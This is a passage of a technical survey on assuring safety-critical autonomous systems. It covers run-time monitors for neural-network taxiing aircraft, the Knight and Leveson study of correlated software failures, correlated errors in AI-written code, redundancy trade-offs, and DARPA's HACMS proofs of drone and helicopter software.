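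They tested the model in simulated conditions that neither it nor the network had seen. With a network trained on afternoon images and tested in the morning, the model classified every case correctly. With a network trained only in clear weather, the results were mixed:

| Test condition | Positions beyond 2 m recognised by the network | The same, by the model | Positions within 2 m recognised by the network | The same, by the model |
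|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

Under cloud, the network detected almost none of its own errors, while the model detected nearly all of them. But the model also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was where it should be. In clear weather near noon, it raised few false alarms but missed a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was out of position. Asaadi and colleagues describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" and acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive.

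Another kind of guard, which needs less computation, uses the network's internal activity. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, extracted rules that link patterns of neuron values to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. Of 11,108 test images, 82.1% passed. The network put the aircraft's heading in the correct band, out of three, for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. It put the aircraft's position in the correct band, out of five, for 62% of all images and 66% of those that passed.

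The gain is modest. Their counts imply that the guard rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong headings, about a third, and also 840 correct ones. Many of the wrong headings it passed may have been small errors near the edge of a band, which the rules were not meant to catch.

To estimate the guard's effect on the whole aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates from the test images. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far. The guard lowered that probability, and the system seldom aborted. The model treats each picture as independent, with an 82.1% chance of passing, so three rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But a shadow that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next, so rejections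 would cluster and the aircraft would abort more often. The analysis also assumes that the pictures in service come from the same distribution as the test images, an assumption that continual assurance is supposed to avoid.

The live trials are harder to assess because DARPA reports that the methods worked on the test aircraft but does not give the number of runs, missed hazards or false alarms. Work on automated taxiing continues. Boeing (2025) describes a Cessna that taxied at a NASA site in California under commands from engineers in a nearby trailer, while pilots on board kept their hands mostly off the controls.

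### The Army's MRZR

HRL Laboratories relied more heavily on proof. Its toolkit, ExACT, analyses a neural network's decisions mathematically instead of sampling them. Its own *HRL Horizons* (2020) describes a simulated vehicle following waypoints on a mountain road. The engineers asked whether the network would ever steer the vehicle sharply left, off a cliff, when the next waypoint was on the right. ExACT found a case within a couple of seconds. When the engineers reproduced the case in the simulator, the vehicle drove off the cliff.

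The team then took a real MRZR to Camp Grayling in Michigan, where it had to distinguish drivable ground from obstacles using lidar (a laser range sensor) and follow a planned path. The team combined neural networks with computer-checked proofs of safety and a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from the mathematical model. For instance, if the tyres slipped more than the model allowed, the proof would no longer apply and the monitor should detect the difference.

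The published evidence is limited. HRL Laboratories says it validated the approach on a "basic version" of the Army's challenge, and DARPA mentions significant improvements over a baseline system, but neither gives figures. HRL planned to work until 2022 on a harder goal, driving over complicated terrain as skilfully as a rally driver.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that a monitor detects 95% of hazardous inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, and that one input in 10,000 is hazardous. These figures are invented. Out of a million inputs:

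| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. If the vehicle checks one image per second, it raises a false alarm every minute or two and misses a hazard about once in 56 hours. Not every missed hazard causes an accident, but that rate is far higher than one failure in 100,000 hours.

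False alarms matter less if the response to them is harmless. Let h be the probability that an undetected hazard causes an accident, and r the probability that the response itself causes one. Without the monitor, a million inputs lead to 100h accidents. With it, the five missed hazards lead to 5h and the responses to 10,094r. The monitor therefore makes the vehicle safer only if

10,094r < 95h, or r < h/106.

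If an undetected hazard causes an accident one time in ten, the response has to go wrong less than about once in a thousand times. An aircraft halting on an empty taxiway can probably meet that standard, but a vehicle halting in combat may not. DARPA (2026) reports that in October 2025 an Army engineer brigade used a heavy vehicle from RACER, the agency's off-road autonomy programme, in a demonstration of combat breaching, which is opening a lane through mines or other obstacles, often under fire. A vehicle that halts partway through the lane is an easy target and blocks everyone behind it.

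Designers of such vehicles can make the response milder, as the Collins team did with its command to slow down, or switch to a trusted backup that continues the mission in a simpler way. They can also require more evidence before the vehicle responds. If the readings were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row would cut false alarms from one in a hundred to one in a million, while the share of hazards detected would fall only from 95% to 86%. But successive pictures of the same road are not independent, so a harmless puddle that triggers the first alarm may well trigger all three. Waiting also uses up time in which the vehicle could have avoided a real hazard.

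Giving the alarms to a human operator does not solve the problem either. An operator who has seen a hundred alarms, only one of them for a real hazard, has good reason to dismiss the next. A Patriot crew trained to trust the alarms would act on all of them, including the false ones.

Later work in the programme moved to a task in which the vehicle cannot stop. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which software predicted the paths of both aircraft and chose between a neural network's avoidance plan and one from a backup planner. The team again included a deliberately defective network. This time the inputs were positions and speeds rather than images. Cofer expected complex vision networks to remain a problem wherever the highest levels of assurance are needed.

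### Reassessment after a software change

An update can make a system worse in places that nobody meant to change. The version of TaxiNet retrained with extra images of the intersection did better there but worse than other retrained versions over the rest of the runway. In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues took a network that met the requirement in 82% of runs and trained it further on intersection images, and its success rate fell to 73%.

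Basing the safety argument on the monitors and the backup can limit the work of reassessment, because engineers can then change the network freely. Cofer reports that the developers of ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for this design, hope that American regulators will let manufacturers update a drone's learned component without recertifying the whole vehicle. This works best when the monitors do not depend on the network. Retraining does not affect a satellite-based position check, but rules drawn from the network's neurons, like those of Păsăreanu and colleagues, are specific to one version, so engineers would have to extract them again.

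Alternatively, engineers can trace which claims an update affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, published by Abeywickrama and colleagues in November 2025, cites a survey which found that maintaining safety cases is still largely manual, costly and prone to error. Abeywickrama's team carried out only the design-time stage of its three-stage framework.

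Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It visits four points in order, slows down if radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. They modelled the robot in two formal tools. One checks the robot's logic, for example that it can never get stuck and that operators cannot override it during an emergency. The other calculates probabilities, such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone. They also wrote a program that reruns the probability analysis and rebuilds that part of the assurance case whenever someone saves a change to the file of properties being checked. Engineers still have to link results from the logic tool by hand.

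The automation keeps the argument consistent with the analysis but cannot check whether either is right. If programmers change the robot's code and nobody updates the model, the assurance case stays the same. A badly expressed property can also go undetected. According to the paper, one formula guarantees that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. As written, the formula requires only that the robot is certain, at some point, to be in that mode during warning-level radiation. A robot that ignored the first warning but obeyed the second would satisfy it.

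The run-time and evolution-time stages are proposals. At run time, monitors would check the assumptions and keep a confidence score for each claim, and a claim would reopen if its score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence in an order based on its cost and how critical the claim is. If the drone from the first section received its heavier missile, the claim about turning distance would become invalid. The claim about position would be uncertain if the missile might block part of the camera's view. The analysis of the flight computer's code would remain valid. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitors, the tools for tracing changes and the treatment of learned components to future work.

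Herd and Heinemann (2026) have since worked on the confidence scores. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses a logic that divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The method combines design-time evidence with safety indicators measured over recent periods of operation. Confidence in a claim rises while the indicators show no violations and drops promptly when one occurs. They accept a departure from exact probability theory to get this quick reaction. They demonstrated the method in simulation, on a driving function that detects the cones around roadworks. Its weakness is that the indicators may miss violations. If a car failed to see a cone and had no other source of information to register the failure, confidence would rise while the car was making mistakes.

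How much to reassess after an update is still an open research question. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, suggests that an update may need only local reassessment if the component keeps its "interface contract", the set of promises that other components rely on. The retrained TaxiNet took the same kind of pictures as input and output the same two quantities as before, but it steered the aircraft worse. A useful contract would therefore have to specify how accurate the network must be in all the conditions where the aircraft operates, and engineers would have to test the new network across all of them to check that it complies.

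## The Knight and Leveson experiment: do different designs fail independently?

The Collins team gave its taxiing aircraft three conventional estimates of position to compare with the neural network's output, but an error in one could spread to the others. When engineers multiply the failure rates of a component and its backup, they assume that the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the other more likely. In the 1980s, computer scientists John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested this assumption for software.

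Knight and Leveson studied N-version programming, in which separate programmers write N versions of a program from one specification. A computer runs every version on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer.

Some industries were already using the technique. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions the Airbus A310, which ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railway signals that turned red if two programs disagreed. Some advocates thought voting would let developers test each version less, and one had suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

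### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program read up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results into a decision. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

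They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. If an unusual radar event occurs every ten minutes, a million inputs represent about 20 years of operation.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times.

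To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often versions should fail together by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

With P₁ as the probability that exactly one version fails, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the versions failed independently, the measured failure rates would make this about 0.000127, or about 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

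Programmers working 3,000 miles apart made similar mistakes. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove the faults peculiar to one program but leave the shared ones.

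Voting still reduced failures. According to the figures in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, single versions failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million and three-version systems on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version systems would have failed on about one input in a million.

### The objections

Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students had attacked the experiment. The critics argued that students working without a prescribed method had not really done N-version programming, and that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's published description. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the programmers' own testing, and the programs were more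 reliable than any for which UCLA had published failure rates.

The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with stricter methods. The researchers removed 82 faults before accepting its six versions, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

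The objection about size is harder to dismiss, because the programs were a few hundred lines long and real military systems can have millions. Knight and Leveson correctly pointed out that UCLA's programs were also small, but that does not make either experiment representative. They accepted that using students was a limitation of all these studies, but doubted that professionals would make more varied mistakes. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

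*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* settled the narrower statistical question by replicating the result. A group led by Dave Eckhardt at NASA's Langley centre, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Voting among groups of three programs again cut the average failure rate, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

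### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt already had an explanation. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), he and Larry Lee started from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

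P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would expect if the programs failed independently. The second, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programmers can therefore work in complete isolation and still produce programs that tend to fail together.

Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs, the hard ones, and zero on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one input in 1,000. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on one input in a million. But they can fail only on the hard inputs, so they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. If the first version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second has a one in ten chance of failing too.

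Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below 10^-9 if failures were independent, but under their model it takes 17. Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would write a version that fails on a particular input, a majority vote of three versions fails on it 65% of the time, and a vote of five fails 68% of the time.

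The model explains why engineers should not assume independence, but it does not give them a number to use instead. They would need many versions of a real product to measure θ for it. The formula also describes an average over all the programs that might have been written, so a particular system can be more or less reliable than that average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, notes that some three-version systems from the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

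Engineers therefore have to test the particular combination they have built, which is feasible if the target is modest. They need about 46,000 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails on a random occasion when it is needed) is no worse than 10^-4. Testers completed such a trial for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Such a trial is infeasible at the far lower failure rates that airliners require. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli consider subjective arguments for independence too weak to replace it.

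### Deliberately different methods

Designers can do more than keep their programmers apart. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In theory, two versions can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

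The same formula applies to the drone from the first section, which finds its position with a satellite receiver and a camera. Suppose the enemy jams the receiver on 1% of flights and fog hides the ground on 1%. The receiver has a 10% chance of being badly wrong when it is jammed, as does the camera when there is fog, and each works the rest of the time.

| Jamming and fog | Flights on which both sources are wrong |
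|---|---|
| Never occur on the same flight | None |
| Are unrelated | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Always occur on the same flight | 1 in 10,000 |

In every row of the table, each source is wrong on one flight in a thousand. The rows differ only in how often the two conditions coincide, which an enemy can partly control. An enemy who jams only on foggy days moves the drone from the second row to the third.

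Littlewood and colleagues see no way, at present, to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance from the 1986 data. They found a negative one in another experiment, but the review describes that case as rather contrived. A very different method can also make the system less reliable if it produces much worse programs. The advice to use different methods is sound, but nobody can say in advance how much it will improve reliability.

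### Correlated errors in AI models

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, which limited N-version programming to a few critical systems. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile-interceptor experiment using these agents. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 attempts passed the 200 tests.

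Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including every admitted program from OpenAI's Codex. The rest did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

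Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. They consider this strong evidence that the technique is useful. But the gain looks smaller given that one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and that the groups that did fail mostly failed on the same 419 inputs. The figures are what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault. In that case, 31% of all groups of three would contain at least two of those programs, and voting would not correct the shared fault in those groups.

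Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 language models, some of them several generations old. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the request made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made little. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which ordinary tests are also most likely to omit.

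These experiments used AI to write conventional programs. When the model itself is the component, the closest evidence comes from question answering. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The comparison is slightly biased against voting, because the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers. But it shows that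 a designer who can find the best component may lose reliability by letting weaker ones outvote it.

The studies disagree about whether better models are more independent, but they measured different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* counted identical wrong answers and found that more accurate models were more alike in their errors. Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same test and found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. A designer cannot rely on either trend for two networks that recognise vehicles from the air. Testers would have to run both networks on the same images, including plenty of hard ones, and count the images on which both fail.

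### Different sensors, one program: the Uber crash

Sensors that work on different physical principles are a better source of diversity than two networks that process the same image. The system can still fail if its software combines the sensors' data badly.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar soon afterwards. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict in time that she would cross in front of the car. The software's designers had not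 allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could have served as a heterogeneous backup, was off. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere.

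Multiplying the radar's chance of missing a pedestrian by the lidar's would have been irrelevant here, because both detected her. Both sensors fed one program, and its faults affected everything they detected. A simpler rule, such as braking for any solid object that stays close to the car's path, would not have depended on how that program classified the object. It would also have produced more false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid.

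### Does redundancy make systems too complex?

The disabled brakes illustrate how safety systems can interfere with each other. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices add complexity, which causes accidents nobody foresaw. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents involving nuclear weapons, extended the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Each extra component can fail in a way that disables the rest. People also check less carefully when they think someone else is checking, and organisations may use the apparent safety margin to take greater risks.

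Aircraft engines illustrate the first of these effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that each engine fails on one flight in 10,000, that the aircraft can fly on any one engine, and that one failure in 100 throws out debris that destroys the aircraft.

| Engines | Chance of losing the aircraft on a flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 in a million |
| 2 | About 2 in a million |
| 3 | About 3 in a million |

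Adding a second engine makes the aircraft about fifty times safer, but adding a third makes it more dangerous. The calculation supports Sagan's warning about adding more and more backups, but it is not a reason to leave out the first backup.

For software, the evidence also favours some redundancy. Every controlled experiment known to Littlewood and colleagues found multiple-version systems more reliable on average than single versions. They also knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design in the safety-critical systems that used the technique, including several Airbus families. They treat this record as weak evidence, since single versions might have done as well, and accept that the added complexity could cancel the benefit.

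Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777. Keeping the versions separate would have meant restricting conversations between software and systems engineers, and Boeing relied on those conversations to catch mistakes in the requirements. Diversity can therefore increase requirements errors while reducing errors of another kind.

How much complexity redundancy adds depends on how the components are joined. In a reactor protection system with two channels, either channel can shut down the plant on its own, so little extra machinery is needed. This design causes more false shutdowns, but a reactor can tolerate them. A drone in flight cannot safely shut down, so it needs some way to choose between conflicting channels, and that mechanism can introduce new faults. Designers can limit the added complexity by pairing the complex channel with a simple, proven one, as Bloomfield and Rushby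 recommend.

Better engineering does not answer Sagan's point about people: the Gettysburg had a full crew and still fired on a friendly aircraft.

### Fleets of identical drones

Sending 100 drones on a mission gives a force plenty of redundancy against failures that strike one drone at a time, such as a broken propeller or a hit by a single missile. But if all 100 run the same software, they share its faults, just as the Patriot batteries at Dhahran shared a design.

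Suppose each drone in a fleet of 100 has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the fleet loses one drone per mission on average, and the chance of losing ten or more is below one in a million. If all the failures instead come from one shared fault, triggered by a condition that affects the whole fleet, the average loss is still one drone per mission, but the fleet loses no drones on 99 missions out of 100 and every drone on the other. A commander who knows only the failure rate of a single drone cannot tell which situation the fleet is in, and even with the shared fault, 20 missions in a row without a loss would be likely.

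Copies of the same software can fail at different times, because they seldom receive exactly the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software in slightly different states. The pair survived 82% of software failures. In another experiment, researchers reran faulty programs from Knight and Leveson's collection with slightly altered versions of the inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, the chance of failing again ranged from zero to 99%.

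Drones that approach a target from different directions gain some of this protection. One drone might mistake a decoy for a tank while another, viewing it from a different angle, does not. The Patriot's clock error depended on the time since the last restart, so batteries that restarted at different times would not all have lost their targets at the same time. But small differences between drones don't protect against a wrong map, a bad software update that reaches all of them, or an enemy trick that reliably fools every copy.

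Mixing two designs in the fleet would limit the loss from a fault that only one of them has, but it would also slow the collection of evidence about each design. A hundred identical drones that each fly for 1,000 hours provide 100,000 hours of experience with one version of the software. The same fleet split evenly between two designs provides only 50,000 hours with each. The force would also have to maintain both designs, keep two safety cases up to date and still look for faults the designs share. A cheaper measure is to send each software update to part of the fleet first, which protects the other drones from a new fault but not from old faults that both versions contain.

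## DARPA's HACMS programme: proving drone and helicopter software correct

When every drone in a fleet runs the same software, an attacker who finds one fault can use it against all of them. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to eliminate such faults by proving software correct. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines high assurance as functional correctness plus suitable safety and security properties, and proposes using tools to generate code from formal specifications.

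*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) was written by three people who managed the programme. The programme ran in three 18-month phases. Researchers developed their methods on a small open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

### Rebuilding the software

The quadcopter originally ran one large program with no security. The team rewrote much of its flight control and communications software in Ivory, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Attackers often take control of a system by exploiting these errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its own part of the computer's memory. Ivory's tools translate each program into C, a common programming language, and the resulting code cannot contain memory errors.

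Ivory's companion language, Tower, describes the software's tasks and the connections between them. From one description, the tools generate both the code that connects the tasks and a model of the whole system for engineers to analyse, so the model is less likely to differ from the code. After the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and nearly all its original functions. Ivory does not guarantee that a program calculates the right answer, so a flight controller written in it could still turn left when it should turn right.

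Few aircraft can have all their software rewritten, so the second phase added some ordinary, unproven software. The quadcopter now had two computers, like the helicopter. A flight computer kept it stable and controlled the motors, while a mission computer communicated with the ground station, directed the route and ran a camera program on Linux. The mission computer used seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. seL4 kept the camera software and the critical software in separate partitions.

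*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers, describes how Boeing's engineers made the same change to the helicopter. They first ran the unaltered mission software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security, but it allowed them to split the software into separate virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts to run directly on seL4, and left the camera and Wi-Fi software in Linux.

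### From a sentence to a proof

On the quadcopter, an authentication component checks every command from the ground station, and the mission computer can reach the flight computer only through this component. The designers therefore wanted a guarantee that nothing the camera software does can alter the component.

To state this formally, let s(x) be the contents of memory location x when the system is in state s, and let owner(x) be the component that the location belongs to. A policy P lists the pairs (a, b) for which component a may change b's memory. Every component may change its own, but the pair (camera, authentication) is not on the list. In simplified form, seL4's integrity property is:

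For every state s that the system can reach, every step from s to s′ that component a causes, and every location x, if s′(x) ≠ s(x), then (a, owner(x)) is in P.

The full theorem also lets a component send messages through approved channels, which changes the receiver's message buffer and can wake it up.

The proof works by induction. Engineers show that the system starts in a state that matches the policy, and then that nothing a component does can take it from a matching state to one that doesn't match. If the component runs an ordinary instruction, the processor's memory protection, which the kernel sets up, blocks any write outside the permitted area. If the component calls the kernel, the kernel first checks for a capability, a record of which operations the component may perform on which object. Camera software that tried to stop the authentication component would have no such capability,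 so the kernel would reject the call.

Engineers repeat this reasoning for every kind of request. They also prove that no request can give a component more authority than the policy allows. The state after each step therefore still matches the policy, and the same argument applies to the next step. Unlike the accuracy of the Patriot's range gate, this property does not degrade as the computer runs.

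All this reasoning concerns the kernel's specification, a mathematical description of what it should do. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) had already proved that the C code always follows the specification:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the specification.

If nothing in the larger set lets the camera software alter the authentication component, the same is true of the smaller set. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of the argument, so nobody has to rely on the mathematicians to have avoided mistakes. On some processors, automatic tools extend the proof from the C code to the compiled program.

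The theorem holds for any software in the camera partition, including malicious software or a neural network that nobody understands. A force could retrain such a network every month without redoing the proof, as long as the partitions and channels stayed the same.

But the theorem limits only what the camera software can overwrite. The software can still send false data through its permitted channel, which seL4's developers consider the worst an attacker in that partition could do. The mission manager checks the data but might accept a false position that looked plausible, which is a large gap in the protection for a drone that steers by its camera.

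The third phase added some protection against bad decisions by giving both aircraft a geofence, which stops them from leaving a set area because of an attack or an ordinary software fault. The geofence is a guard, a monitor that can override the component it watches. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the helicopter's geofence software functionally correct and that seL4 protected it from tampering.

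Proof also suits the first section's claim that no other software can cancel the drone's order to turn back. It cannot establish the claims about position error and turning distance, because they depend on the sensors, the airframe and the wind.

### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. The main ones are:

| Part of the system | Assumption |
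|---|---|
| Processor | It works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Other devices | Any device that can write directly to memory behaves properly |
| Low-level code | About 340 handwritten lines (on ARM processors) are correct, including those that manage the processor's caches |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and set it up correctly |
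| Compiler | It translates the C code correctly, unless the proof for that processor extends to the compiled program |
| Proof tools | The underlying logic is consistent and the proof assistant has checked this proof correctly |

Engineers must add one more assumption, that the specification and the policy describe what they actually want.

The assumption about devices matters for a drone because a faulty or malicious camera that could write directly to memory might bypass the kernel. Designers can add hardware that restricts each device to its own area of memory. For the proof that secrets cannot leak between partitions, NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where seL4 began, required designers to disable direct memory access altogether. That proof does not cover information that leaks through the timing of operations.

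Compiler testing gives some idea of how much these assumptions matter. Fisher and colleagues cite researchers who used random programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert, which comes with a proof of correctness. CompCert's verified middle section had none of the bugs that the researchers found in the same part of every other compiler. Its bugs were in an unverified section and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct.

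The kernel proofs also do not amount to a proof about the whole aircraft. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the quadcopter would discard every malformed or unauthenticated message, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a more cautious account. The proof about the program that sets up the partitions covers a model of the program, not its code. The proofs about communication cover only one kind of channel, and the link to the overall security analysis is informal.

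### The security trials

DARPA hired professional testers to attack the vehicles before the work began and again after each phase. The early trials went as follows:

| Trial | Time and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, with documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Six weeks, with documents and source code | The testers could not break in remotely |
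| Both aircraft after phase 2 | Six weeks, with documents, source code and administrator rights in the Linux partition | The testers could not break in remotely, leave the partition or disrupt the flight |

In the original trials, the testers were able to take over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they chose. After phase 2, they attacked the quadcopter from inside the Linux partition while it was flying. They destroyed the camera application, but every function needed for flight kept working. In February 2017, the Little Bird flew itself around hills in Arizona while malicious software attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

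The trial after phase 1 is weak evidence for the value of proof itself. The original quadcopter had no security, so ordinary authentication and careful programming would also have made the testers' task much harder. The phase 2 trial is more informative because the testers started inside the mission computer, next to the software they wanted to reach. To isolate the contribution of the proofs, they would also have had to attack an unproven kernel in the same arrangement. Six weeks without a successful attack by a deliberate opponent also do not give a failure rate. Such trials are better at exposing assumptions that the designers have missed.

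The rules also excluded physical access, attacks on the hardware and radio jamming. An enemy in wartime will jam drones and sometimes capture one.

### Cost, and proofs written by AI

The helicopter's safety pilot felt no difference in handling with the verified software, and seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel. The main drawback was the labour required. Designing and programming seL4 took about two person-years, while verifying it took about 20, of which 11 went on the proof and nine on the methods and tools behind it.

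The seL4 proof took 480,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of C. At the same rate of effort, a million lines of military software would need 2,000 person-years, although later projects can reuse some of the tools. Experts were also scarce, and one study estimated in 2006 that there were fewer than 5,000 worldwide. HACMS limited the work by reserving the most demanding proofs for the software that protects everything else. seL4's developers say engineers can now build such systems for less than traditional testing costs, but they have an interest in that conclusion.

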